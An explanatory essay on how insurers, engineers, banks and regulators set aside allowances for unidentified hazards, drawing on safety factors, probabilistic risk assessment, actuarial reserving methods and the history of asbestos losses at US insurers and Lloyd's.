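# How insurers, engineers, banks and governments allow for hazards they have not identified, and what carries over to advanced AI

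## What an allowance for unknown hazards is and the forms it takes

An allowance for unknown hazards is anything an organisation sets aside against causes of loss that it has not identified. Insurers and banks hold money, engineers add strength, space agencies leave part of their mass and time budgets unused, and governments keep emergency services that can respond to many kinds of crisis. All of them must decide how much to set aside without knowing which events it will have to cover. Developers and regulators of advanced AI face the same problem, and they have a much shorter record of losses to learn from than exists for fires, bridges or reactors.

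The main cables of the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in New York in 1883, are an early example. In his *Report of the Chief Engineer of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge* (1877), Washington Roebling gave the cables a margin of safety of six, meaning they could bear about six times the load he expected. He wrote that the margin was for weathering of the wire, imperfect manufacture, growth in the weight of the bridge, and the need to keep the wire within its elastic limit. He did not list fraud by a supplier. In July 1878 he reported that the wire contractor, J. Lloyd Haigh, had been replacing approved wire with rejected wire before delivery. *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016) recounts that Roebling estimated that up to 221 of the roughly 3,400 tons of wire in the cables was rejected wire, and that a margin of about five remained. He made Haigh supply another 150 wires for each cable free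 of charge. The bad wire could not be removed and, according to *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment* (Sayenga, 2018), is still there.

### Three kinds of hazard

A known hazard is one whose frequency people can state with some confidence, such as house fires in a large city. An underappreciated hazard is one that somebody had identified but judged far less likely or severe than it was. An unknown hazard is one that nobody had identified when the allowance was set.

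The three commercial reactor accidents that had melted a core by the end of 2012 roughly illustrate known, underappreciated and unknown hazards. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett examined them in a NASA-funded study, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They count Fukushima as a known risk, though they concede that some would call it underappreciated and that a single accident cannot settle the matter. Before Three Mile Island, analysts had considered a loss of emergency cooling water but not the poor diagnostic equipment in the control room that made it more likely, so the hazard was underappreciated. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a type outside the scope of existing risk analyses, so that accident is the closest of the three to an unknown hazard.

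Many events that people describe as unforeseeable turn out to be underappreciated hazards. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, complains that government and industry use both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before acting on the risk. GARP's *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* points out that the 2008 financial crisis and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy all followed warnings that went largely unheeded. Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, similarly concluded that many unidentified project risks could have been identified. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, says that perhaps most were knowable. He writes that investigators often find someone working on the project had the key knowledge, but it never reached the people in charge.

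Some hazards seem foreseeable only in hindsight. Once a chain of events has happened, it looks obvious, and an investigator can nearly always find a memo that seems to predict it. The National Academies, discussing chemical releases, propose reading the safety analyses of similar facilities as a fairer test. If those analysts included the chain of events, the omission was probably avoidable, but if they also missed it, the investigator should suspect hindsight.

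Even so, whether a hazard is underappreciated or unknown depends on whose knowledge counts. Before the wire bids came in, Roebling, the chief engineer, had written to a member of the bridge's board advising an investigation of Haigh. He therefore suspected Haigh, but his reasons for the margin of six do not include fraud. A worry that stays in a colleague's letter is effectively unknown to whoever sets an allowance, but it is much easier to deal with than a hazard nobody has thought of, because asking around can uncover it.

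### Expected loss, reserve, capital and the PRA

Expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, and 1 in 500 burns down in a typical year at a cost of $200,000 each, it expects 20 fires and $4 million of claims a year.

In insurance, a reserve is money an insurer holds for claims on cover it has already sold. If five of the year's fires have happened and the insurer has not yet paid for them, it needs a reserve of $1 million. Capital is money a firm holds beyond its expected losses so that it can survive unusually large ones. If fires happen independently, chance alone will produce 30 or more in about one year in fifty. A year with exactly 30 costs $6 million, so the insurer needs $2 million of capital to get through it.

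All these figures depend on the rate of 1 in 500. Suppose that one builder put the same faulty wiring into 1,000 of the houses, and that a hot summer causes fires in a tenth of them. The 100 extra fires add $20 million in claims, ten times the capital the insurer held for bad luck. The hazard was underappreciated if the insurer's surveyors knew of the wiring and thought it harmless, and unknown if nobody had noticed it, but the claims are the same in either case.

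Engineers who work with rare accidents lack the insurer's long record, so they calculate the probability of an accident from its possible causes. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and add up their probabilities. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reports that nuclear utilities and their US regulator have used the method since 1975. In a simplified example, a plant can overheat in two ways. The main pump fails in 1 year out of 100 and the backup fails to start 1 time in 100, so both fail in 1 year out of 10,000. Outside power fails in 1 year out of 1,000 and the emergency generator fails to start 1 time in 20, so both fail in 1 year out of 20,000. The total probability of overheating is 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, a year.

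Any sequence missing from the list enters that sum as zero. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) named incompleteness as the method's principal weakness. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), by the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives an example: fire assessments of the time counted the damage that flames did to cables but left out the smoke. Listing is still useful, and the same paper credits probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with uncovering significant accident sequences that decades of regulation by engineering judgement had missed. A careful list makes the unlisted remainder smaller but doesn't show how large it is. Benjamin and colleagues argue that adding nothing for that remainder amounts to assuming it is small.

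### The forms an allowance takes

Money is the most flexible form because it can pay for a loss from any cause. Insurers and banks hold it as reserves and capital. In project management, "reserve" means budget held back for later costs, and managers distinguish contingency, which covers risks they have identified, from management reserve, which covers work nobody foresaw. Money can only compensate for a loss after it happens, and no amount can make up for some losses.

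Extra strength is meant to prevent a loss before it happens. A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure is designed to bear to the greatest load expected in use. According to Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006), safety factors in standard accounts of structural mechanics are meant to allow for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, possibly unknown ways of failing, and human error. Only the variation in loads and materials is suited to statistical estimates, and even there data on extreme values are scarce. Some fields add a fixed margin instead of multiplying by a factor. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep a minimum distance between aircraft.

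Spare time and spare mass serve projects in much the same way. A spacecraft team that plans to use every kilogram the rocket can lift cannot switch to a heavier part if a test goes badly. NASA routinely requires its suppliers to keep margins on cost, schedule, mass and thrust, as Benjamin and colleagues observe, but safety policies for spacecraft and reactors traditionally required no margin on the calculated probability of an accident.

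Their remedy is to scale up that probability using a margin ratio, which is the probability of loss from unknown and underappreciated hazards divided by the probability of loss from known ones. With a margin ratio of 4, the true risk is five times the calculated one, so a programme that will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew must show a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500. This method doesn't require anyone to identify the missing hazards, but someone has to justify the choice of ratio.

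General-purpose capability is an allowance made up of equipment, people and skills that are useful in many emergencies. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon in 1970, the crew used the lunar module as a lifeboat and, as NASA recounts, came home with the help of engineers on the ground. The module had its own oxygen, power and engine, so it could make up for a range of failures in the main craft. If the explosion had happened on the way back from a landing, the crew would already have discarded the module.

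An organisation can also decline to carry the risk. An insurer may exclude a cause from its policies or stop selling them, and a chemical engineer may replace a flammable material with one that cannot burn, which Hansson calls inherently safe design. Or the organisation may pass the risk on, either to a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) or to the state through a backstop, a government promise to pay part of the losses that private insurers will not carry alone. Replacing the flammable material removes a danger, while exclusions and backstops only change who pays for the damage. A householder whose policy excludes a cause may not realise that they would have to pay for it themselves.

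### Estimates and protective rules

Whatever their form, some allowances are estimates of the risk that the analysis missed, and others are protective rules. With a margin ratio, for example, the overlooked risk is estimated at about so many times the calculated risk, and experience can prove that estimate wrong. A protective rule requires a safeguard, such as lifeboats, whatever the analysis has or has not missed. The two kinds can be told apart by whether they change with the calculated risk. If that risk fell by half, an allowance based on a margin ratio would fall by half too, while the number of lifeboats would stay the same.

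Hansson argues for protective rules using the example of an imaginary ship. A PRA puts the chance of its sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save. The same money would save many more people elsewhere. Hansson says a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result may be a disaster.

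An example with invented numbers tests that reply. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a billion per voyage, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the real chance of sinking is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and the cost per life saved drops from $1 billion to about $1 million. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of error. An economist could reply that this is simply a better estimate, and that the lifeboats have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test after all. But that result depends on the two invented figures of 1 in 1,000. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the chance that it is itself mistaken, and where nobody can supply those figures, the rule has to be justified without them.

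Nuclear regulators had this argument over defence in depth, the practice of placing several layers of protection between a reactor and the public. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described two schools. "Rationalists" set a numerical safety goal, use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to check that the plant meets it, and then add protection in proportion to the uncertainty in the PRA. "Structuralists" ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and insist on some provisions, such as a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely the accident looks. The committee noted that, on a purely rationalist view, a plant might conceivably meet its goal for large releases of radiation with no containment at all.

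The committee complained that arbitrary appeals to defence in depth had held up sensible changes, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. The paper attached to its letter proposed a compromise, with fixed requirements for the main lines of defence and requirements based on uncertainty for the details beneath them. It also noted that neither school has a reliable way to tell when protection is sufficient. Protective rules have a standing weakness here because they avoid a guess about the missing hazards, and so give little guidance on how much to spend.

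In banking, the allowance is a capital requirement. Regulators tie most of a bank's required capital to the measured riskiness of its assets. They also require capital of at least 3 percent of the bank's exposures, a leverage ratio that BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework* describes as simple and not based on risk. A bank with $100 billion of exposures must therefore hold at least $3 billion of capital, even if it would need only $2 billion according to its risk models.

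Many allowances combine an estimate with a protective rule. A code committee may estimate a safety factor from past failures, and every designer then applies it as a rule. It is still useful to ask whether an allowance relies mainly on the estimate or the rule, because the two need different evidence. An estimate needs a history of surprises in comparable systems, and it is only as good as the comparison. A protective rule can be adopted without such a history, which makes it the more natural choice for a new technology, but it helps only if the safeguard works against the hazard that occurs.

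### Four questions to put to any allowance

1. What sets its size?
2. What does it protect against?
3. What evidence corrects it?
4. What happens when it is too small?

The Brooklyn cables had a safety factor of six because that was the accepted figure, according to Sayenga. Roebling used his judgement to adjust the factor for other parts of the structure. He gave the anchorages a factor of less than three, because there he had only "granite and gravity" to deal with and could think of far fewer things to go wrong. The cable margin was meant to cover the causes he listed, but it also covered any other cause that weakened the wire by a moderate amount, though not a hazard elsewhere in the bridge, such as a fire in the foundations.

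Roebling got his evidence by luck and by counting, when the inspectors noticed that the pile of rejected wire never grew. The bridge's survival since then shows only that the margin has been large enough so far, under loads that fell when the city removed heavy trains and trucks. The outer wrapping still hides the condition of most of the wire. If the margin had been too small, the cables could have given way with people on the deck. A surprise that uses up part of an allowance also leaves less for the next one. Roebling told the trustees that a margin of at least five was perfectly safe, "provided nothing further takes place".

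## Estimating unpaid claims from past claims

In the house-fire example, the insurer knew about every fire it still had to pay for, but an insurer that closes its accounts on 31 December usually also owes money for accidents that nobody has told it about. A driver injured on 30 December may not claim until February, and a patient harmed by a surgeon may take years to sue. Actuaries, the specialists who estimate what insurers owe, call the cost of these claims IBNR, short for "incurred but not reported".

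Despite its name, the term often also covers growth in claims already reported, as when a sore neck turns out to be a spinal injury. *The Actuary and IBNR* (Bornhuetter and Ferguson, 1972) argued for this broader definition, and *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for trainee actuaries, uses it.

Insurers rely on the estimate much more for some types of insurance than for others. Friedland gives US industry figures for accidents in 2007, as they stood at the end of that year. For damage to cars, insurers had already paid 91 percent of the expected total, and IBNR made up 2 percent. For one common form of medical malpractice cover, they had paid 1 percent, and IBNR made up 93 percent.

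### The chain ladder

The chain ladder is one of the most widely used ways to estimate IBNR. The actuary first groups claims by accident year, the year the injury or damage happened, and records the total reported by the end of that year and each later year. The amounts in this invented example are in millions of dollars.

| Accident year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
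| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 100 | 150 | |
| 2025 | 120 | | |

The actuary next works out how fast claims grow. They rise from 100 to 150 in the second year, a factor of 1.5, and from 150 to 165 in the third, a factor of 1.1. Applying both factors to the 120 reported for 2025 gives 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198. Subtracting the 120 already reported leaves an IBNR of 78 for 2025. The 2024 claims have only the third year's growth left, from 150 to 165, so their IBNR is 15 and the insurer needs 93 in all. If claims were still arriving after the third year, the actuary would also choose a "tail factor" for growth beyond the end of the table.

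Factors in real data vary from year to year, so actuaries average them. In Friedland's data on US private car insurance, reported claims grew by 15.9 to 18.4 percent from the first year-end to the second in each of five successive accident years. The method works well when the history is that steady, but it assumes that the future will resemble the past. Friedland lists what must stay stable for this to be true, including how the insurer handles claims, the mix of claim types and the policy limits.

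### The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method

The chain ladder can give a poor estimate even when every cause is familiar. If the 120 reported for 2025 includes one freak loss of 20, multiplying the whole amount by 1.65 adds 13 of IBNR because of that loss, even though it has no bearing on the claims still to come. Bornhuetter and Ferguson wanted to keep such losses from distorting the reserve, especially in new or volatile lines of insurance where data are thin.

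In their method the actuary starts with a prior estimate of what the whole year will cost, typically the premiums multiplied by the share of premiums that the insurer expects to pay out in claims. Say this prior is 180. The two growth factors multiply to 1.65, so by the end of the first year the insurer should have heard about 1/1.65 of the total, or 60.6 percent. The remaining 39.4 percent is still to come:

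IBNR = 180 × (1 − 1/1.65) ≈ 71

That figure does not depend on the 120 actually reported. Adding the two gives an estimated total of 191 for the year, compared with 198 from the chain ladder.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson's example uses the same factor of 1.65. They expected losses of $7.6 million, which gave an IBNR of just under $3 million. Applying growth factors to the $4.25 million of reported claims would have given about $2.8 million. For an insurer with a stable record, they took the prior from that record. Where the ratio was hard to choose accurately, they recommended a high one, though not so high as to cause trouble with the tax authorities. The high ratio is a rough allowance for ignorance, and its size depends on the actuary's judgement.

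Insurers were still using both methods in 2015, when *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*, by a working party of the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, listed them among the techniques normally used for claims on past events.

### Why both miss an unrecognised cause

Suppose that a product the insurer's customers sold in 2025 slowly causes a disease. The first claims for the disease will arrive in 2045, and the total will eventually reach 300. None of the 120 reported so far comes from the disease, so when the chain ladder multiplies that 120 by 1.65, the resulting 78 of IBNR is entirely for ordinary claims.

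Past growth factors already reflect surprises that surfaced within the period the table covers. If new causes had regularly produced late claims in that period, the factors would be higher. But Friedland's car insurance table covers only ten years, and some claims take much longer to emerge. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, generally appears 15 to 50 years after a person first breathes in the fibres, according to Cross and Doucette's *Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities* (1997). Only the tail factor could allow for claims that late, and the actuary has to choose it without data from those years.

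The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method has the advantage that it can produce a reserve before any claims arrive, but its prior of 180 is based on the causes the insurer had in mind when it set its prices. If the prior includes nothing for the disease, neither does the reserve, which is 39.4 percent of the prior.

The actuary could add 20 to the prior for causes nobody has thought of, but the formula would then release this money on the timetable of ordinary claims. The insurer would hold 7.9 of the 20 after the first year, 1.8 after the second and nothing after the third, 17 years before the first claim. An allowance for slow-acting unknown hazards therefore needs its own timetable as well as its own amount.

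When the claims do come, they distort the growth factors too. The chain ladder assumes that growth depends on the age of an accident year. Hayne, in *Forecasting Mass Action Losses Using a Hybrid Development Model* (1994), observed that asbestos claims emerged for old and recent accident years at about the same time. During 1982, for example, claims for 1968 accidents might have grown by much the same percentage as claims for 1975 accidents. One reason was publicity, which prompted people to claim regardless of when their injury had begun. The UK's Latent Claims Working Party (1990), which studied slow-emerging claims, described the same effect for the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Claims surged after television programmes warned users about it, and eventually came to four or five times the manufacturer's total insurance cover.

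Suppose that a new cause adds 33 to every accident year during a single calendar year. A year that would have grown from 100 to 150 reaches 183, a factor of 1.83. One that would have grown from 150 to 165 reaches 198, a factor of 1.32. A year that had finished growing at 165 also reaches 198, a factor of 1.2. An actuary who uses all three factors unadjusted will project 120 × 1.83 × 1.32 × 1.2, or about 348, for the newest year, because the calculation counts a single shock three times. An actuary who excludes the shock as a one-off will project 198. If the same cause will add 33 to the newest year once, the right answer is 231, but an actuary can't work that out from the table without knowing what caused the claims.

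Dismissing late claims as a one-off can be expensive. Bornhuetter and Ferguson gave an example in which an unexpected $200,000 of claims appeared on old policies at an insurer whose business was growing by 30 percent a year. If the claims reflected a lasting change, every later year would need a similar addition. A simple rule based on the latest year's experience gave a reserve of $1.95 million, but the insurer needed $3.04 million.

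### Old policies and new court rulings

These delays matter because insurers traditionally sold liability cover as occurrence policies, which cover injury or damage that happens during the policy period, even if the claim arrives decades later. An insurer that sold such a policy in 1965 cannot raise its price or cancel it in 1995. Stanovich notes in *Claims-Made Policies* (2023) that most US commercial general liability policies are still of this type. Woleben and Zawacki (2026), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, report that in 2025 Continental Casualty, a large US insurer, was still facing higher costs than it expected on known asbestos and pollution accounts.

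The courts can also change what an old policy covers. Imagine a worker who breathed in asbestos from 1950 to 1959 and fell ill in 1980, and a manufacturer that bought a new policy every year. Judges have used several theories to decide which policies must pay:

- Under the manifestation theory, the injury happens when doctors could first diagnose it, so only the 1980 policy pays.
- Under the exposure theory, it happens while the worker is breathing in fibres, so the ten policies from 1950 to 1959 can be called on.
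- Under the continuous theory, it runs from the first breath to the diagnosis, so all 31 policies can be called on.

An insurer that covered the manufacturer only in 1970 would owe nothing under the first two theories but might have to pay under the continuous theory. It could not have learned from its claims records which theory applied. In a 1981 case brought by the Keene Corporation, a US court found the policy wording ambiguous and let the company claim on any policy in force at any point from first exposure to manifestation. Cross and Doucette found that later decisions had mostly followed a continuous theory or, in some cases, an exposure theory.

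Policy limits cap an insurer's loss, and the limits on old policies could be low. Cross and Doucette suggest $50,000 for a basic policy sold in 1948, compared with $1 million in 1977. But some policies limited only the payment for each occurrence, and courts disagreed about whether the occurrence was the manufacturer's decision to make asbestos products or each victim's claim. If each claim counted separately, an insurer might have to pay the limit many times over.

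Legislators can also expose insurers to new claims on old policies. The Latent Claims Working Party gave US pollution and UK deafness claims as examples. In Britain, a 1963 change to the time limits for suing allowed workers deafened by noisy machinery to sue. The first such claim succeeded in 1971, and by the late 1970s insurers faced large numbers of claims.

### Claims-made policies

Insurers responded by selling claims-made policies, which cover claims that arrive during the policy period, provided the injury happened after a "retroactive date" stated in the policy. MyNewMarkets' *The Difference Between Occurrence and Claims Made Liability Coverage Forms* explains that the industry wanted to end the uncertainty over which policies, and how many, would have to pay for slow-emerging losses. Marker and Mohl's *Rating Claims-Made Insurance Policies* (1980) describes an early switch by St.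 Paul Fire and Marine, the largest US malpractice insurer and Mohl's employer. A published discussion of their paper dates the switch to 1975 and says that a significant part of the market followed. By 2009, most professional liability policies were claims-made, according to Insurance Journal's *Medical Liability Policies Are Typically Claims-Made* (2009).

Suppose a surgeon fits an implant in 2025 and it fails in 2040. Under occurrence cover, the insurer that sold the 2025 policy pays. Under claims-made cover, the insurer that sold the 2040 policy pays, and by then it may have heard about the implant and raised the price. An unrecognised cause can still surprise a claims-made insurer, but only for the year or so until the insurer can change its terms. The insurer also has almost no unreported claims to estimate, because a claim that arrives next year belongs to next year's policy, but it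 must still allow for growth in the claims it already has.

The surgeon bears much of the risk that the insurer has shed. If the insurer excludes the implant in 2035, the surgeon has no cover for the failure in 2040. A surgeon who retires in 2030 has no cover for it either, unless an extended reporting endorsement covers claims made after the last policy ends. McClenahan (1988), an actuary, showed that a continuous series of claims-made policies followed by such an endorsement leaves the insurer with the same liability as a series of occurrence policies. An insurer that guarantees the endorsement in advance therefore takes back the long exposure.

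### How actuaries treat latent claims

Actuaries can fairly answer much of this by saying that nobody should use these methods for latent claims. The Latent Claims Working Party defined these as a category of claims that insurers had not anticipated when they sold the cover and that took more than five years to arrive on average. For asbestos, Cross and Doucette state that traditional methods based on past development "cannot be used" because past claims do not represent future ones, claims growth does not depend on the age of the policy, the diseases lie dormant for long periods, and court decisions determine how claims are spread over the years. In their alternative, the actuary projects the total claims against each manufacturer the insurer covered, divides them among the years in which the manufacturer's policies must respond, and works out how much falls within the insurer's own limits.

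Madigan and Metzner's *Reserving for Asbestos Liabilities* (2003) also considered asbestos data unsuitable for a development table, because the harm built up over many years and insurers could not tie a payment to a single policy. It urged actuaries to talk constantly with claims staff. Haidu's *Estimating a Reinsurer's Liabilities For Asbestos and Environmental Losses* (1996) offered a separate procedure for any latent losses that historical data cannot accurately reflect.

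This reply works for causes that somebody has recognised. In Hayne's account of asbestos, general liability claims began to show unexpected late growth in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which insurers did not at first analyse separately. Insurers then traced much of the growth to asbestos and removed those claims from the general data. Actuaries built models of exposure and disease only after that, and they had nothing to model before the late growth appeared.

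Even the "unknown" part of an asbestos model covers claims from a known cause. Madigan and Metzner recommend a separate estimate for unknown sources of liability, such as policyholders who may yet face asbestos claims. Cross and Doucette leave unidentified defendants out of their model but suggest estimating the cost of these defendants from the rate at which new ones have appeared. Neither approach helps to estimate claims from a hazard that nobody has yet identified. The Latent Claims Working Party expected that unforeseen latent claims would always arise. It considered AIDS as a possible source of latent claims and thought it unlikely.

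US professional standards allow actuaries to leave unrecognised causes of claims out of their estimates. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007), an actuary's central estimate is the expected value over the range of "reasonably possible outcomes". That range may exclude extreme events if nobody can reliably estimate their contribution to the average, and the actuary need consider only reasonably foreseeable factors. The Actuarial Standards Board (2026) reports that in 2025 it approved a proposal to revise the standard. European rules are stricter, because an insurer's best estimate must also allow for events not in data (ENID). A US insurer can follow the 2007 standard and hold no reserve for causes that nobody has recognised, so its capital has to absorb any resulting losses.

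## How insurers reserved for asbestos

Asbestos is the best-documented hazard that insurers had not recognised when they sold their policies. AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, estimates in *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* that US insurers will eventually pay about $100 billion for asbestos losses. They were still adding to their asbestos reserves in 2024, half a century after workers began to win damages from manufacturers.

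### From exposure to claims

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat and electricity. Builders put it in roofing and ceiling tiles, and during the Second World War the US government required it as insulation on naval ships. Millions of Americans had worked with asbestos before the government restricted it in the early 1970s, according to the *Report & Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2001* (2001) of Equitas, the company that took over the old liabilities of the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, usually appears 15 to 30 years after exposure, and mesothelioma often takes longer. Someone who insulated ships in 1943 might not have fallen ill until 1978.

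Workers first claimed against their employers, under compensation laws that limited the damages. In 1972 Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, won damages from the manufacturers instead. The court ruled that the manufacturers had a duty to warn users of the danger and were liable for failing to do so, without further proof of fault. By 1982, Equitas says, claimants had filed more than 25,000 claims against about 300 defendants, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

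The manufacturers passed the bills to their liability insurers, and after the Keene ruling one worker's illness could reach decades of policies.

The number of defendants grew as well. Johns-Manville, the world's largest supplier of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and eight more large US companies did so in the 18 months before Equitas published its 2001 accounts. By then, claimants were each suing more companies. Equitas argued that this should not increase what any one claimant recovers, because it only gives the claimant more companies to collect from. But it does change which insurers pay, because an insurer that had avoided asbestos manufacturers could still have covered a distributor.

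### Projecting claims from the people exposed

Once insurers know the cause, they can estimate future claims from the number of people exposed instead of from past claims. In an invented example, a manufacturer's insulation exposed a million workers to asbestos, and epidemiologists expect 10,000 of them to develop mesothelioma. If 60 percent of those 10,000 sue the manufacturer and receive an average of $200,000, the cost is $1.2 billion. Another 20,000 workers receive $10,000 each for scarred lungs, which adds $200 million. The total is $1.4 billion, so an insurer whose policies cover a quarter of it needs a reserve of $350 million.

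An insurer can estimate the number of cancers from medical research, but not the number of people who will sue. If 100,000 workers claim for scarring instead of 20,000, with no more people ill than before, the total rises to $2.2 billion and the insurer's share to $550 million.

Johns-Manville's 1988 plan for leaving bankruptcy relied on a projection of 83,000 to 100,000 future claims. By March 2001 the trust that took over its liabilities had received more than 512,000 claims. Equitas attributed much of the surge in claims across the industry to people whom asbestos had not harmed. It had an interest in saying so, because it was paying such claims. But some US courts awarded damages for scarring that caused no detectable impairment, so a forecast of serious illness would have missed many valid claims.

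### Lloyd's of London and Equitas

Lloyd's is a market where many separate syndicates sell insurance. Until the 1990s, individual investors called Names backed the policies, with unlimited personal liability for their share. Each syndicate legally lasted one year. After three years, it normally closed its accounts by paying the following year's syndicate to take over any remaining claims, which was called reinsurance to close.

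The payment had to cover every future claim on the old policies, including claims from causes nobody had identified. MacKenzie (1996), in *The Lloyd's Litigation*, explains that everyone involved thought the old policies would bring no more claims, so the amount paid for future asbestos claims would have been negligible. But the liabilities still passed from each year's Names to the next. Someone who became a Name in the 1980s could owe money on policies written decades earlier, having received almost nothing for taking them on. Once the danger was known, the next syndicate would refuse the liabilities or charge a very high price, so the Names who held them could not leave.

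Lloyd's profits did not indicate the losses to come. In The Independent, Eadie reported a record profit of £649.5 million for the 1986 year of account and a loss by 1988, the year membership peaked at 32,433. From 1988 to 1992 the market lost about £8 billion. *New frontiers and greater risk*, an official Lloyd's history, says the losses brought the market "near to collapse".

Asbestos and pollution account for only part of the £8 billion. The rest includes losses from hurricanes, storms and the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform. Lloyd's syndicates and London insurers made these losses worse by often reinsuring one another, so the same loss led to repeated claims within the market. A judge heard that claims for Piper Alpha came to about ten times the net loss the London market had covered.

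Names sued the people who had managed their money. According to MacKenzie, the central issue in the lawsuits over old liabilities was whether underwriters should have known at the time that such claims were possible. In one 1995 judgment, the Names won against the managing agency, the underwriter and the auditors, partly because the syndicate had wrongly closed several years of accounts. Insurers had not known of the hazard when they sold the policies, but professionals could be liable for ignoring it when they passed the policies on.

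In 1996 Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas. Wilkinson and Hertz (1998), in *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal*, put the premium at £14.7 billion and the fund for settling the Names' lawsuits at about £3.2 billion. The reserving project behind the premium took two and a half years. If the money ran short, Equitas could pay only a fixed proportion of every claim. Policyholders would then have had to pursue the rest from individual Names, some of whom would have been dead or bankrupt.

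Equitas began with a surplus of £588 million, or 5.6 percent of its net outstanding claims, to cover errors in its estimate of those claims. By March 2001 it had added more than £1.8 billion to its claims reserves, three times the opening surplus, although reinsurers bore some of the increase. It stayed solvent because it settled claims on good terms, struck favourable deals with reinsurers and earned more on its investments than it had assumed, and its surplus had grown to £700 million.

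Most of the trouble came from asbestos, by then a well-known cause of claims. In the year to March 2000, Equitas added £1.5 billion to its asbestos reserves, before discounting for investment income, and raised its forecast of new claims. Claims exceeded the new forecast within a year, and Equitas added another £1.7 billion.

Equitas eventually bought protection in case its reserves proved too low. In deals completed in 2007 and 2009, National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, took over the claims and provided $7 billion of cover above the reserves held in March 2006. Equitas' *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2026* (2026) records that higher estimates had used up 62.4 percent of that extra cover by March 2026. US asbestos claims were the largest cause of the increase in estimates that year. In 2009 Equitas put the chance that the cover would be sufficient at 96.9 percent, and by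 2026 it had lowered this to 88.5 percent.

### Successive estimates of the US loss

AM Best estimates US insurers' "ultimate" losses, meaning everything they have paid and will ever pay, after reinsurance. It publishes one estimate for asbestos and another for environmental claims, such as the cost of cleaning up polluted land. The combined estimate was $106 billion in 1995, according to Sochurek (2025) of the claims consultancy KCIC. Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* covers the 2012 increase, and Insurance Journal covers the 2016 increase.

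| Estimate (US$ billion) | Asbestos | Environmental | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2012 | 75 | 42 | 117 |
| December 2012 | 85 | 42 | 127 |
| November 2016 | 100 | 42 | 142 |
| Year-end 2020 data | 100 | 46 | 146 |
| Year-end 2024 data | 100 | 46 | 146 |

Insurers recognised these losses in their accounts slowly. In 1994, 12 years after the Johns-Manville bankruptcy, their payments and reserves came to about $35 billion, or 33 percent of the $106 billion combined total that AM Best expected. That is roughly a quarter of the present estimate. By the end of 2024, insurers had paid $123 billion and held another $19 billion in reserves, which together covered 97 percent of the present estimate.

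The 97 percent is a share of an estimate that keeps rising, so it offers limited reassurance. When AM Best raised its asbestos figure to $100 billion in 2016, insurers had funded nearly $85 billion, almost all of the previous estimate. For asbestos alone, the unfunded part is now about $3 billion. Insurers' incurred losses, which are the year's payments plus any change in reserves, rose by 37.3 percent in 2024 to $1.5 billion. Two more years of losses at $1.5 billion a year would use up the $3 billion by the end of 2026, and AM Best would then have to raise its estimate again or expect new losses to stop.

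In 2016 AM Best said that new treatments, earlier diagnosis and changing litigation strategies made it difficult to settle on a final figure for asbestos losses. In 2025 it still called the total "extremely difficult" to quantify because of continuing lawsuits, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline* (2025).

Single companies can correct their reserves much more abruptly. In 2002 the UK insurer Royal & Sun Alliance added £371 million to an asbestos reserve of £318 million. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that this and some smaller increases would wipe out the company's profit for 2001. The American insurer Travelers added $277 million to its asbestos reserve in the third quarter of 2025.

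### The survival ratio

A quick check on an asbestos reserve is the survival ratio, which is the reserve divided by a year's payments. US insurers held $14.5 billion for asbestos at the end of 2024 and had paid $1.8 billion during the year:

14.5 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 8 years

Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) gives lower totals from S&P Global, a financial data company. Reserves of $12.37 billion were 8.3 times payments of $1.49 billion, which is almost the same ratio.

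The reserves would last eight years if payments stayed level and insurers added nothing, but neither assumption has held. In 2016, AM Best also calculated eight years for asbestos, which would have exhausted the reserves by about 2024. Insurers kept adding money, so the ratio of reserves to annual payments was again about eight at the end of 2024.

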